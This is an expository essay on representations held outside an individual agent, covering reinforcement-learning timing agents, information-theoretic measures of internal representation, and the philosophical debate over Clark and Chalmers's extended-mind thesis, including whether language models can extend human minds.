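# Distributed representations and cognition outside the individual head

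## What it means for a representation to lie outside one agent

A representation, in cognitive science and artificial intelligence, is a state that stands for something else and guides behaviour by doing so. A pattern of firing in a rat's brain may stand for the rat's place in a maze, and a pattern of numbers in a self-driving car's software may stand for a road sign. Most research looks for such states inside one animal, person or machine. Several related schools of thought, including distributed cognition and the extended mind, hold that this is too narrow because the states that guide an individual often lie partly in its surroundings, in other individuals, or in the conditions under which it learned. These ideas came out of anthropology, philosophy and the study of social insects. Experiments on artificial agents now also bear on them, because a researcher can inspect and change any part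 of such an agent.

*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. It describes simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to measure the gap between two flashes on a screen, then wait for an equal time before turning their gaze to a target. Some agents had a recurrent network, whose activity at one moment feeds into the next, and they developed an internal counter that climbed during the gap and ran down during the wait. Others had a feedforward network, which works out each movement from the current image alone. They also learned the task, though less accurately, by sweeping their gaze along a fixed path, so that the distance travelled grew with the time elapsed.

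The feedforward agent keeps the elapsed time in the direction of its gaze, which lasts from one frame to the next. Its hidden units also vary with the length of the interval, but only because the current image does. Erasing their activations between frames would not hurt the agent's performance.

### Representation, vehicle and content

Researchers don't agree on a definition of representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts existing definitions by what they require. On the most permissive, any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Stricter definitions require the information to be relevant to the system's goals, or to be in a format that the rest of the system could read, and a further version requires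 the system to actually use it. The permissive definition doesn't help much in deciding where representations are located. Almost everything carries information about something, so representations would be everywhere. It is more useful to define a representation as a state that carries information about something, that a system uses to guide its behaviour because it carries that information, and that can be wrong.

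Smoke carries information about fire, yet on an empty mountainside it represents nothing. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, holds that representation requires some system to exploit the correlation. The system must also exploit it in the right way. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. Someone who navigates by the map uses its information about the streets, but someone who soaks up spilled milk with it does not.

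A representation differs from mere information in that it can be wrong. Baker and colleagues compare two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, so she reaches left for an object on the right. Flipping an image loses no information, so her visual states carry exactly as much information about where things are as the other person's, and the amount of information cannot explain her mistake. The natural description is that her visual system misrepresents where things are.

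A theory of representation has to explain when a state is wrong rather than right about something unexpected. If a fox at dusk triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, one could call that state a false "dog" or a true "dog or fox at dusk". This is Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reviews a popular reply, due to Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. That function depends on the state's history and on how other parts of the system use it. This reply fits the feedforward agent fairly well. Training rewarded networks that turned to the target when the gaze had moved the right distance, so the distance has the function of indicating elapsed time. If someone pushed the gaze halfway along the path, the distance would misrepresent the elapsed time.

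The philosopher Frances Egan separates a representation's vehicle, the physical state that has causes and effects, from its content, which is what the state is about. Egan's example in *How to Think about Mental Content* is an adding machine, whose vehicles are physical states and whose contents are numbers. It adds because the states cause one another in a pattern that matches sums. In the timing agent, the vehicle is the direction of the gaze and the content is the time since the flash. Whether a representation lies outside an agent depends on where its vehicle is. Everyone agrees that a thought about Paris has a content far outside the thinker's head, but they disagree about whether the vehicle of a thought or a memory can be outside it too.

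Some theorists doubt that content explains anything. Noam Chomsky, whose position Egan examines, treats talk of content in theories of vision and language as an informal way of sorting internal structures by their role in processing. Egan objects that every mediating state in an intelligent system would then count as a representation, as in the permissive usage.

### The agent boundary and the four places

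Whether a representation lies outside an agent depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn, so any claim that it does should state the boundary. In reinforcement learning, the designer draws it. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, count a robot's camera as part of the environment because the designer picks it and it limits what reaches the learning machinery. The timing agent's gaze similarly falls outside, because the simulation, not the network, stores where it points. A monkey doing the task would move its eye, which most people would consider part of the monkey. Baker and colleagues allow that "internal" could cover the body or even parts of the environment.

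Information that shapes an agent's behaviour can lie in four places. Some is in the agent itself, in its passing activity and its lasting connection strengths. Some is in the population around it, in what other members know or do. Some is in the environment, in the form of trails, notes, instruments or the direction of a simulated eye. Some is in the training protocol, meaning the partners, tasks, rewards and data that shaped the agent. Training is usually over by the time anyone studies the agent, but two agents in identical surroundings may respond to the same mark in opposite ways because they learned under different protocols, and studying the surroundings would not reveal why.

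The information an agent can store in its environment depends on what it can change there. The recurrent agent in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) had to mark off equal intervals while watching a video. At each frame, it could only choose whether to mark an interval, and the next frame came either way. It could not move its gaze, so it could not represent elapsed time as a path of gaze positions.

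"Distributed" has an older meaning in neural-network research that is easily confused with this one. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts a local scheme, where one unit stands for one entity, with a scheme where each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. When a network of the second kind learns that chimpanzees like onions, its estimate that gorillas like them rises too, because the two patterns overlap. All the units still belong to a single network. Martin and colleagues make the same observation about robot designs that split memory among many small reactive units, since none of that memory lies beyond the robot. A representation is distributed in the wider sense when its vehicle lies in more than one of the four places, or when the states that together guide behaviour are spread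 across more than one of them.

### Dependence, parthood and the unit of explanation

The timing agent could support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the agent's behaviour depends on something outside it. Nobody disputes this, and defenders of embedded cognition, who hold that cognition stays inside the organism but relies heavily on things outside it, can accept every instance of it.

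A stronger claim is that something outside the agent is sometimes part of the cognitive process itself. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed this thesis, called extended cognition, in 1998. Defending it requires a principle for distinguishing a part of a process from something that only causes or supports it. Experiments alone cannot supply that principle, because supporters and critics can agree on what would happen under every intervention and still disagree about whether the outside thing is part of the process.

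The most ambitious claim concerns the unit of explanation. Distributed cognition, the approach of the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, takes a group of people and their instruments as the cognitive system to describe. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins treats an airliner's cockpit as the unit and claims that such a system can have cognitive properties that do not reduce to those of the individual pilots. Evidence for this would be an account of the whole system that predicts or explains something that accounts of its individual members leave out. An accident investigator could hold this view, treating crew and instruments as one system, without deciding whether a printed card is part of anybody's mind.

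### The single-agent paradigm and its critics

Most work in these fields follows the single-agent paradigm, the practice of explaining, building and testing intelligence as a property of one bounded agent facing an environment. Reinforcement learning formalizes this paradigm by treating everything outside the agent as environment. At each step the agent takes in an observation, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new observation. Martin and colleagues point out that researchers in the field treat memory as an internal resource whose capacity the designer sets in advance. An agent that performs badly on a task with a long history then seems to need more internal memory.

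Cognitive science has its own version, with the individual mind in place of the software. As Hutchins describes it, cognitive scientists ask how a person's cognitive system represents information, and how it transforms and combines those representations to produce behaviour. They can't see the representations, so they infer them from carefully designed experiments. Hutchins proposes asking the same questions about a larger system, which has the practical advantage that an observer in a cockpit can see many of the representations directly. In his encyclopedia entry *Cognition, Distributed*, he remarks that the boundary of a field's unit of analysis is often a matter of tradition.

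The best-known attack on internal models from within AI is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's "Intelligence without representation" (1991). *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller 2007) describes how Brooks built his robots. Simple circuits connect sensors to motors, and the designer stacks them in layers. In the robot Allen, the lowest layer prevents collisions, another makes the robot wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. Added circuits can block or override the signals of existing ones. No part of the robot builds a model of the room and uses it to plan. Brooks's slogan was "the world is its own best model", meaning that the robot looks again instead of remembering.

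Brooks's robots use more representation than his title, *Intelligence without representation*, suggests. Müller argues that they contain as much or as little of it as conventional AI, and that the real change Brooks made was to give up central control. One robot, Toto, built a graph of the places it had visited and tracked its own position on it. Brooks later remarked that people often criticised the paper for "advocating absolutely no representation", a comment included in the 2020 retrospective of the same title. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a reply published in the same journal volume as Brooks's paper, Kirsh (1991) conceded that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, provided that the creature's perception picks out the right features, but he saw a limit to how far a creature without concepts could go.

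Brooks's robots also show how much an agent can depend on its environment without any outside representation. Allen detects walls by sonar, but a wall stands for nothing else, so it cannot misrepresent anything. The timing agent's gaze represents elapsed time, which no sensor can detect. Cases like the gaze, in which an outside state carries information about something other than itself, are the ones that challenge the single-agent paradigm.

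The idea has appeared in several disciplines. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term stigmergy, meaning coordination through traces left in a shared environment, to explain how termites build together without a plan or a leader. Brooks's paper followed in 1991, Hutchins's book *Cognition in the Wild* and his cockpit study in 1995, and Clark and Chalmers's "The extended mind" in 1998. Deverett and colleagues adapted Grassé's term when they called their feedforward agent's strategy "autostigmergy", in which the agent's own past movements are the trace.

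### Measuring what an agent holds inside

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, disagreed with Brooks. They thought his programme had stalled because complex behaviour requires information that the senses do not currently supply, so they developed a measure of how much of this information an agent carries internally.

The measure uses entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. For a variable X with possible values x, the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits, so four equally likely possibilities amount to 2 bits. Let E be the state of the environment, S the readings of the agent's sensors and M its internal states. Marstaller and colleagues define representation as

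R = H(E : M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M).

The middle expression is the information that the environment and the internal states share, given the sensors. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the environment that remains after reading the sensors, minus the uncertainty that remains after reading both the sensors and the internal states. This quantity is zero for a digital camera, because its memory holds only what came through the lens.

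Suppose a timing agent is equally likely to be at any of four moments after the flash. The elapsed time, the environmental fact that matters, then carries 2 bits.

| Agent | Uncertainty after reading the sensors | Uncertainty after reading sensors and internal states | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze still, internal counter | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Gaze shows early or late half, memory supplies the rest | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
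| Gaze shows the exact moment, no memory | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Gaze shows the exact moment, internal counter as well | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Gaze still, no memory | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Imperfect memory lowers R but does not reduce it to zero. For example, if the one-bit memory in the second row were right only nine times in ten, R would fall from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits.

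Three agents in the table score zero for different reasons. The one with a still gaze and no memory has no information about the time and will fail the task. The one with a counter and a moving gaze has the information both in its counter and through its sensors, and R excludes the internal copy because the sensors already supply it. The agent with a moving gaze and no memory succeeds with nothing stored inside. A low value is therefore informative only when the agent performs well, and even then it justifies only further investigation. If the agent does well and R is near zero, whatever information it needs about the moment is reaching it through its senses as it acts, and the researcher should ask whether that information comes from a trace in the environment or from the behaviour of another agent. The training protocol needs to be examined separately, because connection strengths that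 stay fixed during recording have no entropy, so R cannot detect what training stored in them.

Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, using four sensors with a blind spot in the middle. They evolved two kinds of controller, each in 200 separate runs of 10,000 generations. R rose with success over the generations in both. Among the finished controllers, R correlated with success for networks of logic gates (0.55) but not for artificial neural networks (−0.10), the best of which still made 77 of 80 decisions correctly. How much an agent stores inside is evidently a poor guide to how well it does unless one also knows its design. R also depends on which features of the world the experimenter includes in E. This study used four, such as whether the block was moving left or right.

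The image on the timing agent's screen always correctly shows where the gaze points, but it can be wrong as a record of elapsed time if something has disturbed the gaze. Sensor information can therefore misrepresent, though Marstaller and colleagues leave it out of their definition of representation partly on the ground that it always correlates truthfully with the environment and so cannot. R was built to measure internal representation, so an R of zero leaves open whether a representation exists outside the agent.

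### The substitution test

The substitution test can narrow down where a representation lies by changing one of the four places, holding the others fixed, and checking whether the behaviour persists. An experimenter might erase the marks in an environment, swap an agent's partner for a stranger, or train a new agent under different rewards. For the timing agents, the experimenter could lock the gaze during the interval. The feedforward agent should then lose track of time, while the recurrent agent, which barely moves its gaze during the interval anyway, should still be able to measure it.

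What a substitution test shows depends on whether the agent can learn again after the change. Deverett and colleagues replaced a recurrent network with a feedforward one and trained each from scratch. The timing behaviour largely survived, because the feedforward agent learned to keep the information elsewhere. If they had instead disabled the counter in a trained recurrent agent, its timing would presumably have collapsed. A test with retraining shows whether the task requires the information to be kept in a particular place, while a test without retraining shows whether this particular agent relies on that place.

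Either way, the test shows only that the behaviour depends on something, because any cause of the behaviour would pass. Yetman needs both his map and his glasses to find his way around Toronto, but the glasses carry no information about the city's streets. He quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that neural network researchers now call practically any causal step between input and output a representation, and he intends his own conditions to be harder to meet. The state must carry information about some feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable behaviour that copes with small changes in circumstances, and the state must play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He states these conditions for a system's internal states, so whether a map or a trail can qualify again depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

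Because a representation can be wrong, introducing an error may be a more precise test than removal. Suppose an experimenter shifts the feedforward agent's gaze forward along its path during the wait, by the distance it normally covers in a fifth of a second. If the gaze's position stands for elapsed time, the agent should reach the target about a fifth of a second early, whereas if the gaze is only a necessary support, like the glasses, the shift might disrupt the timing in any number of ways.

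## The philosophical argument that minds extend into tools, and its critics

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is the best-known attempt to say when a tool is part of a person's thinking rather than just a support for it. It argues first that cognitive processes can extend beyond the body, and then that beliefs can too.

### Extended processes and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers compare three ways a person might judge whether a shape on a screen would fit into a socket. The person can turn the shape in imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen, as players of the computer game Tetris do. In the third case, set in the future, a neural implant turns the shape as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers think that the implant's work would be part of the person's thinking, and that the computer's work differs from it only in happening outside the skull.

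1. Suppose that something outside the head does a job in a task, and that we would readily call the job cognitive if it went on inside the head. Then the outside thing is part of the cognitive process. This is the parity principle.
2. If an implant rotated the shape inside the player's head, we would readily call the rotation cognitive.
3. The computer does the same job as the implant.
4. So the computer's rotation is part of the player's cognitive process for as long as the player uses it.

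The premise about the implant is less secure than it looks. Akagi (2009) points out in a master's thesis on the argument that a stone would not think just because it was inside someone's head, so being in the head cannot be what makes the implant's work cognitive. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark describes a Martian whose species evolved the same fast-rotation equipment. Few people would deny that the Martian rotates shapes mentally. This example removes the worry that an implant is only a gadget, but it still relies on the reader's sense of what is cognitive.

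Wheeler (2011) argues in *In Search of Clarity about Parity* that the parity principle does not require an outside process to work the way a human brain does, though readers often take it that way. To apply the principle, one imagines the process moved into the head with its workings unchanged, then asks whether it is cognitive. A critic who calls it cognitive only after the move is relying on location alone, and whether location matters is the point in dispute. Wheeler adds that the principle does not define what is cognitive, so anyone who uses it needs a separate standard for that.

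Another objection is that a real cognitive resource is always available to the person, whereas the button stays behind when the player leaves the machine. Clark and Chalmers accept that reliability matters, but they don't think it favours the brain in principle. An engineer who always has a slide rule on his belt can count on it, and the brain loses some of its abilities during sleep or drunkenness.

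### Otto's notebook and extended beliefs

Someone might do long multiplication on paper without any of their beliefs being on the paper, so Clark and Chalmers treat beliefs separately. Their argument about beliefs relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. On this view, pain is the state that injuries typically cause and that makes people complain and want it to stop.

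Their example has two characters. Inga has an ordinary memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, and he writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. Both hear of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto looks up the address and walks there. The argument continues:

5. Stored information is a belief if it plays the right role in guiding reasoning and action, wherever it happens to be.
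6. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, because the address was in her memory, ready for use.
7. The address in the notebook plays the same role for Otto.
8. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the vehicle of that belief was partly outside his body.

The most common objection, according to Clark, is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark calls this the Otto two-step. He replies that one could equally say Inga at first believes only that the address is in her memory. Nobody describes her that way, because she uses her memory automatically, and Otto uses his notebook the same way. This reply works as long as Otto really does use the notebook automatically. If he has to wonder whether he wrote the address down, he does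 have beliefs about the notebook, and they help explain what he does.

Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's a clear case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can get at the information easily, he automatically endorses what he reads, and the entry exists because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They have doubts about requiring past endorsement, because people might also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception, and Clark later drops this requirement. By the remaining three criteria, a book in one's home library does not count as part of the mind, and neither does Google on a phone, because its results need checking. Other people usually don't count either, though a partner in an unusually interdependent couple might.

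Clark and Chalmers do not extend their argument to consciousness, and they allow that the brain alone may determine a person's experiences. But much of what psychologists call cognitive, such as retrieving a memory, goes on unconsciously, so an outside process could be cognitive without being conscious. If only conscious beliefs were real beliefs, as a critic could insist, Otto's would be ruled out, but so would Inga's belief about the museum until she thinks of it, along with nearly everything else that people ordinarily say they believe.

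### Content externalism

Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but he once wrote the wrong address, 51st Street, in his notebook, so he walks to the wrong street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are the same.

The argument that minds extend into tools resembles an older doctrine, content externalism, which holds that a thinker's surroundings help determine what her thoughts are about. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge defended it in the 1970s. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. When a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth each think that water is wet, their internal states match, but she is thinking about water and her double is thinking about XYZ.

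Putnam's claim, however, is about the content of thoughts, and the extended-mind thesis is about their vehicles, the physical states that carry that content. The rivers have no effect on the woman's thinking as it happens. If she travelled to Twin Earth this morning, her thoughts would still be about water because of her history on Earth, and she and her double would behave identically. Otto's notebook is part of his present environment and affects where he walks today, whereas the rivers are more like a finished training protocol. One can accept Putnam's claim and still hold that every vehicle of thought is in the head, so content externalism gives the extended-mind thesis no support.

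### Coupling and parthood

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse extended-mind theorists of a "coupling-constitution fallacy". They say these theorists conclude that an object is part of a thinker's cognitive apparatus because it interacts closely with the thinker. The paper opens with a joke about this inference, in which Clark explains that a pencil worked out a sum because it was coupled to a mathematician. Yet motor neurons interact closely with muscles without being part of them. If constant availability and trust were enough, a rock that someone always carried and trusted would be part of that person's memory.

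In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that part of a thinking system need not itself think. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex does not think that there is a spiral in front of the monkey, but it is part of the system that does. Likewise, nobody claims that a pencil or a notebook thinks. The conditions on Otto's notebook are meant to determine when an object belongs to a system that thinks. Clark adds that his critics need coupling as well, because even if some objects were the right sort of thing to be parts of a mind, only their connections could determine whose mind they belonged to.

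Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, denies that it is a fallacy to infer parthood from coupling. The two relations are different, but one could still be a reliable sign of the other. Having kidneys is different from having a heart, for example, but biologists can infer that an animal with kidneys has a heart. She argues that if we don't assume in advance that a mind ends at the skin, the way to find out where it ends is to look at what is coupled to what.

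Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling a tool to a mind does not prove that the tool is part of that mind, but Clark and Chalmers's argument also assumes that stored information counts as a belief because of the role it plays. Given that assumption, the inference is valid, so a critic has to reject the assumption or deny that the notebook plays that role. Piredda's defence will persuade only those who already accept that the skin is not a boundary of the mind, which is much of what Clark and Chalmers set out to show.

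### Derived content

Adams and Aizawa think that a process is cognitive because of its own nature, whatever it is coupled to. They propose a "mark of the cognitive" that requires non-derived content and certain kinds of causal mechanism. Derived content is meaning that comes from a convention, as when the word "dog" means dog because people settled on that meaning. A thought about dogs has non-derived content. Nobody agreed that a certain pattern of neural activity should mean dogs, and nobody could have, because we can identify the pattern only by working backwards from what the person is thinking. The entries in Otto's notebook are English words, so all of their content is derived.

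Clark offers a counterexample. Picturing two overlapping circles to solve a logic problem is clearly thinking, yet the overlap stands for the members two groups share only by convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention governs circles on paper. Nobody could picture a car before cars were invented, but the mental picture of a car doesn't get its meaning from convention, and neither do the pictured circles. They seem to be right. Clark's better example is a race of Martians whose brains store images of printed pages and read them back later. The writing in those images has its meaning by convention, but it would be strange to deny that the images are part of the Martians' memory.

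Clark also asks when a process must involve non-derived content. While Otto is reading his notebook, many states in his brain have such content. At other times, the notebook entry counts as a belief only because of what would happen if he read it. Clark adds that a part need not have every property the whole system needs. Perhaps a cognitive system must be capable of conscious awareness, but it does not follow that each of its parts must be.

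Adams and Aizawa had conceded that it is unclear how far every state in a cognitive process must involve non-derived content, which Clark and Piredda took as leaving room for the notebook. Adams and Aizawa answer that they meant things like punctuation in a mental sentence, and that a process with no non-derived content at all is not cognitive. The notebook by itself fails this test, but the process of Otto reading the notebook passes. The test therefore cannot be used to determine where the cognitive process ends, because one has to draw its boundary before applying the test.

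The objection also applies only to signs whose meaning depends on people's agreement. Nobody agreed that a certain gaze direction in the feedforward timing agent should stand for a certain time. On Millikan and Dretske's account, the gaze direction therefore has non-derived content as much as an internal counter does. The programmers chose the task for both agents, so their choice doesn't make the content derived in one but not the other.

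### Mechanisms and the need for a theory of cognition

The requirement about mechanisms rests on findings from psychology. People remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, and they group items into chunks. A list in a notebook shows neither effect. Tools also have little in common, and Adams and Aizawa ask what principle could cover string, a rock and a DVD player. They doubt that a single science could cover both brains and tools.

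Clark replies that he never claimed that notebooks work like brains. Suppose that Otto sees a car accident. If he keeps the colour of the car in his head, an experimenter can later give him a false memory of it, but the same technique will fail if he has written the colour down. In both cases the colour he retrieves guides his answers in the same way, and Clark thinks that this is enough for belief. He also defends the idea of a science that covers both brains and tools, pointing out that geochemistry is doing well even though chemistry and geology have different vocabularies and techniques. Piredda adds that the peculiarities of human memory are a poor test of what counts as memory, since an animal could have a memory that lacked them.

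Adams and Aizawa are not persuaded by the mere possibility of a science that covers people and their tools. They want to see a regularity that holds across both. Their challenge seems fair, because Clark offers an analogy and points to the young field of human-computer interaction, but he identifies no such regularity.

Wheeler, who defends extended cognition, agrees with its critics that it needs a theory of what makes something cognitive, as long as the theory does not mention location. Clark would rather rely on ordinary judgement, because he suspects that the mechanisms of thought are too varied for any one theory to cover. Wheeler replies that ordinary judgement already places thinking inside the skin, so it is a poor way to settle this dispute, and that the mechanisms cognitive scientists describe have more in common than Clark supposes. No one has such a theory yet, and Adams and Aizawa,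 two of the critics, admit that psychology has no settled account of what is cognitive.

### The embedded alternative

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Robert Rupert prefers the embedded view, on which thinking can depend on a person's surroundings but stays within the organism. He could therefore accept every case of such dependence that a defender of extended cognition offered.

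Rupert illustrates the embedded view with someone who wants to speak to a friend. If the friend is the only other animate thing in the room, the person can find them with a quick look for signs of life, without keeping a detailed internal model of the room and comparing each object in it with a stored picture of the friend. The room makes the internal task much easier, so a psychologist who ignored it would credit the person with far more internal machinery than they have. But the psychologist can explain this without saying that the room is part of anyone's mind.

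One common argument for the extended view is that nobody can understand human thought without understanding its setting, so the setting must be part of thought. Rupert replies that nobody can fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He treats the embedded and extended views as competing hypotheses, and if they explain the evidence equally well, he prefers the embedded view because it requires less change to existing theory.

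Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Explaining everything Otto does by his beliefs about his notebook adds a term to every explanation, which the extended view removes. This argument is reasonable for a man who consults the same notebook all day, but much weaker for the friend in the room, where the setting changes with each conversation and only the person stays the same. The embedded description is probably simpler for most brief encounters with tools. The extended description has its best chance where the coupling between person and tool is lasting, but even there its defenders still have to show that it predicts something the embedded one does not.

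### How far the mind would spread

Another worry, known as cognitive bloat, is that once a notebook counts as part of someone's mind, there is no principled limit on what else does. Clark and Chalmers raise this worry when they ask whether a person's cognitive state might be "spread across the Internet". They answer that the further a case is from Otto's, the less clearly the word "belief" applies, and that in some cases there may be no fact of the matter. For example, if someone often says "I don't know" without checking their diary, its contents are less clearly among their beliefs. Akagi calls the conditions on the notebook ad hoc because they describe Otto's case rather than follow from the argument.

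Piredda adds a restriction from Clark's later work. An outside element belongs to the process only when the thinker produces it and then takes it back in to drive the thinking further. Speakers do this with gestures, writers with drafts, and Otto with the entries he writes and later reads. A library book does not meet this condition, because its reader did not write it.

Mark Sprevak turned the worry into an argument against functionalism. In Akagi's reconstruction, functionalists want to allow that Martians with very different brains could have beliefs, so they must define the role of belief loosely. But a loose definition covers more than Otto's notebook. Everyone in a library would believe the contents of its books, and anyone with a graphing calculator would know integral calculus. Sprevak thinks these results are absurd, so he rejects functionalism.

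Several philosophers have tried to block this conclusion. Akagi argues that Sprevak confuses extended cognition with extended mentality. A calculator might be part of a person's computation, and so part of a cognitive process, without giving the person any knowledge of calculus. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* distinguishes what makes something a psychological state from what makes it a human belief. Human beliefs may need links to consciousness or deliberate judgement that Martian states would not, and notebook records may lack those links. Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, criticises Sprevak's argument but also denies that the kind of functionalism Clark relies on implies an extended mind.

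These replies preserve functionalism but weaken the case that Otto's notebook holds some of his beliefs. If a belief must be connected to the person's other mental states in the right way, the notebook may not meet that condition. If cognition can extend where belief cannot, the argument about the rotating shape survives even if the argument about the museum fails. Extended processes are easier to defend than extended beliefs, because calling an external rotation part of a problem-solving process implies nothing about what the person believes.

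### Complementary parts

The parity principle leads people to look for similarities between notebooks and brains, and critics can always point to differences. Later defenders of the extended mind, including John Sutton, Robert Wilson and Clark, made those differences part of their argument. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Wilson and Clark's description of inner and outer contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". On this view, written notes are useful because they do not shift and blend as memories do. *From computers to cultivation* gives the example of multiplying very large numbers with pencil and paper, where the page holds intermediate results that the person would otherwise forget.

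Complementarity answers the objection that notebooks lack the quirks of human memory, since a resource with the same quirks would add less. It also fits how people choose tools. But unlike the parity principle, it provides no rough test of whether an outside thing belongs to a mind. Yetman's glasses complement his eyes very well but are still only a support. A defender of embedded cognition can also agree that tools help most when they do what brains do badly. So complementarity explains why outside resources matter so much but leaves open whether they are parts of the mind.

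The argument that minds extend into tools yields testable claims. If a person and a tool are well integrated, the pair should be able to do things that neither can do alone, and the best tool for a given person should depend on the weaknesses of that person's memory.

### Language models and the notebook conditions

Clark has continued to apply these ideas to new technology. The abstract of Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) says that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how people think about the promises and threats of AI. This raises the questions of whether a person's mind might extend into a language model, and whether a language model might itself extend into something else.

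*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a system called Digital Andy. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that gives a model relevant documents along with each question and leaves its internal parameters unchanged. Smart, Clowes and Clark split 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, into passages and stored them in a database, each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, a program converts it into the same kind of list and adds the closest passages to the prompt, either 20 paragraphs or 5 longer sections. A GPT model then answers in Clark's voice.

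Digital Andy resembles a machine version of Otto because it answers questions about Clark's work using a store outside the model. Smart and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it is not an extended system, and that the reasons are relevant to building systems that are. Clark is a co-author, so even a leading defender of the extended mind does not think dependence on an outside store is enough to make a system extended. One difference from Otto is clear from the design: Otto decides when to open his notebook and writes its entries himself, whereas in Digital Andy a separate program searches the store, and the model neither starts the search nor writes the passages.

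It is also unclear whether cognition can extend outward from a machine. Clark has held that extended cognition remains centred on an organism, with the brain as its most active part. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this and proposes that online systems could incorporate people as outside resources, with the machine at the centre. The parity principle does not exclude this, since it concerns the job that a part does. However, the conditions on the notebook assume someone who trusts and endorses information, and it is much harder to say what would count as trust or endorsement in a language model.

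Automatic endorsement is the condition that causes trouble for people who use language models. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that Otto does not check his notebook, but that people should check a language model's output. They cite a 2024 study in which models' stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not their answers were right. They also report that teams of humans and AI go wrong mainly by accepting the AI's output automatically. So someone who uses a model well does not meet the condition, and the model is, in their words, "consulted, not extended". They prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's idea of "AI extenders", which does not require automatic endorsement.

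Margondai and colleagues are right that careful users fall outside Clark's conditions, but the condition that users accept a resource's answers without checking describes what they do, not what they ought to do. If many people treat a model this way, they meet the condition. The awkward consequence is that a model becomes part of someone's mind only when that person uses it carelessly. A defender of the extended mind could accept this, since biological memory also misleads people who trust it too much. Alternatively, the defender could relax the condition to allow occasional checking, since people sometimes check their own memories too. The objection would also weaken if models became as reliable as a well-kept notebook, because users would then have less reason to check them.

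Kim Sterelny raised a related problem long before language models were in wide use. According to Clark, Sterelny argued that notebooks and other outside records lie in a shared space where other people can tamper with them, so sensible users stay on their guard, while signals inside the body need no such vetting. Clark replied that people often don't stay on their guard. Many users of language models don't either, which makes Sterelny's point more pressing, because a company can change a model overnight without the user noticing.

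The other conditions raise fewer difficulties. A phone makes a model constantly available, though Clark, according to New Scientist, worries that people who extend their minds into online services will suffer if the services go down. Ordinary chatbot answers fail the requirement of past endorsement, if one keeps it, because the model composes them on the spot and the user has never seen them before. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes a further condition, that the user be able to maintain the resource. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) places generative AI in a separate category between intended and extended cognition. A user who keeps personal notes in a model's memory is closer to Otto than one who asks it a question about history, so whether a model counts as part of the user's mind may depend on how it is used.

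### What argument leaves to evidence

Philosophical argument has settled that something can't be excluded from a mind just because of its location, or included just because it is used often. It has also clarified what is in dispute. Adams and Aizawa grant that minds could extend beyond the brain and deny only that they actually do. Clark replies that he and Chalmers claimed only that extension would occur in fairly easily imagined circumstances, and left open how common it is.

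Whether any real person is in Otto's position is an empirical question. To answer it, someone would have to find out how often the person consults the notebook, whether they verify its entries, and what they do when it is wrong. Clark says that whether there can be a full science of the extended mind is also an empirical question. The strongest support for his side would be the kind of evidence Adams and Aizawa ask for, a regularity that holds of people together with their tools. Proofs about how much internal memory an outside record can replace are relevant, as are studies of crews and their instruments.

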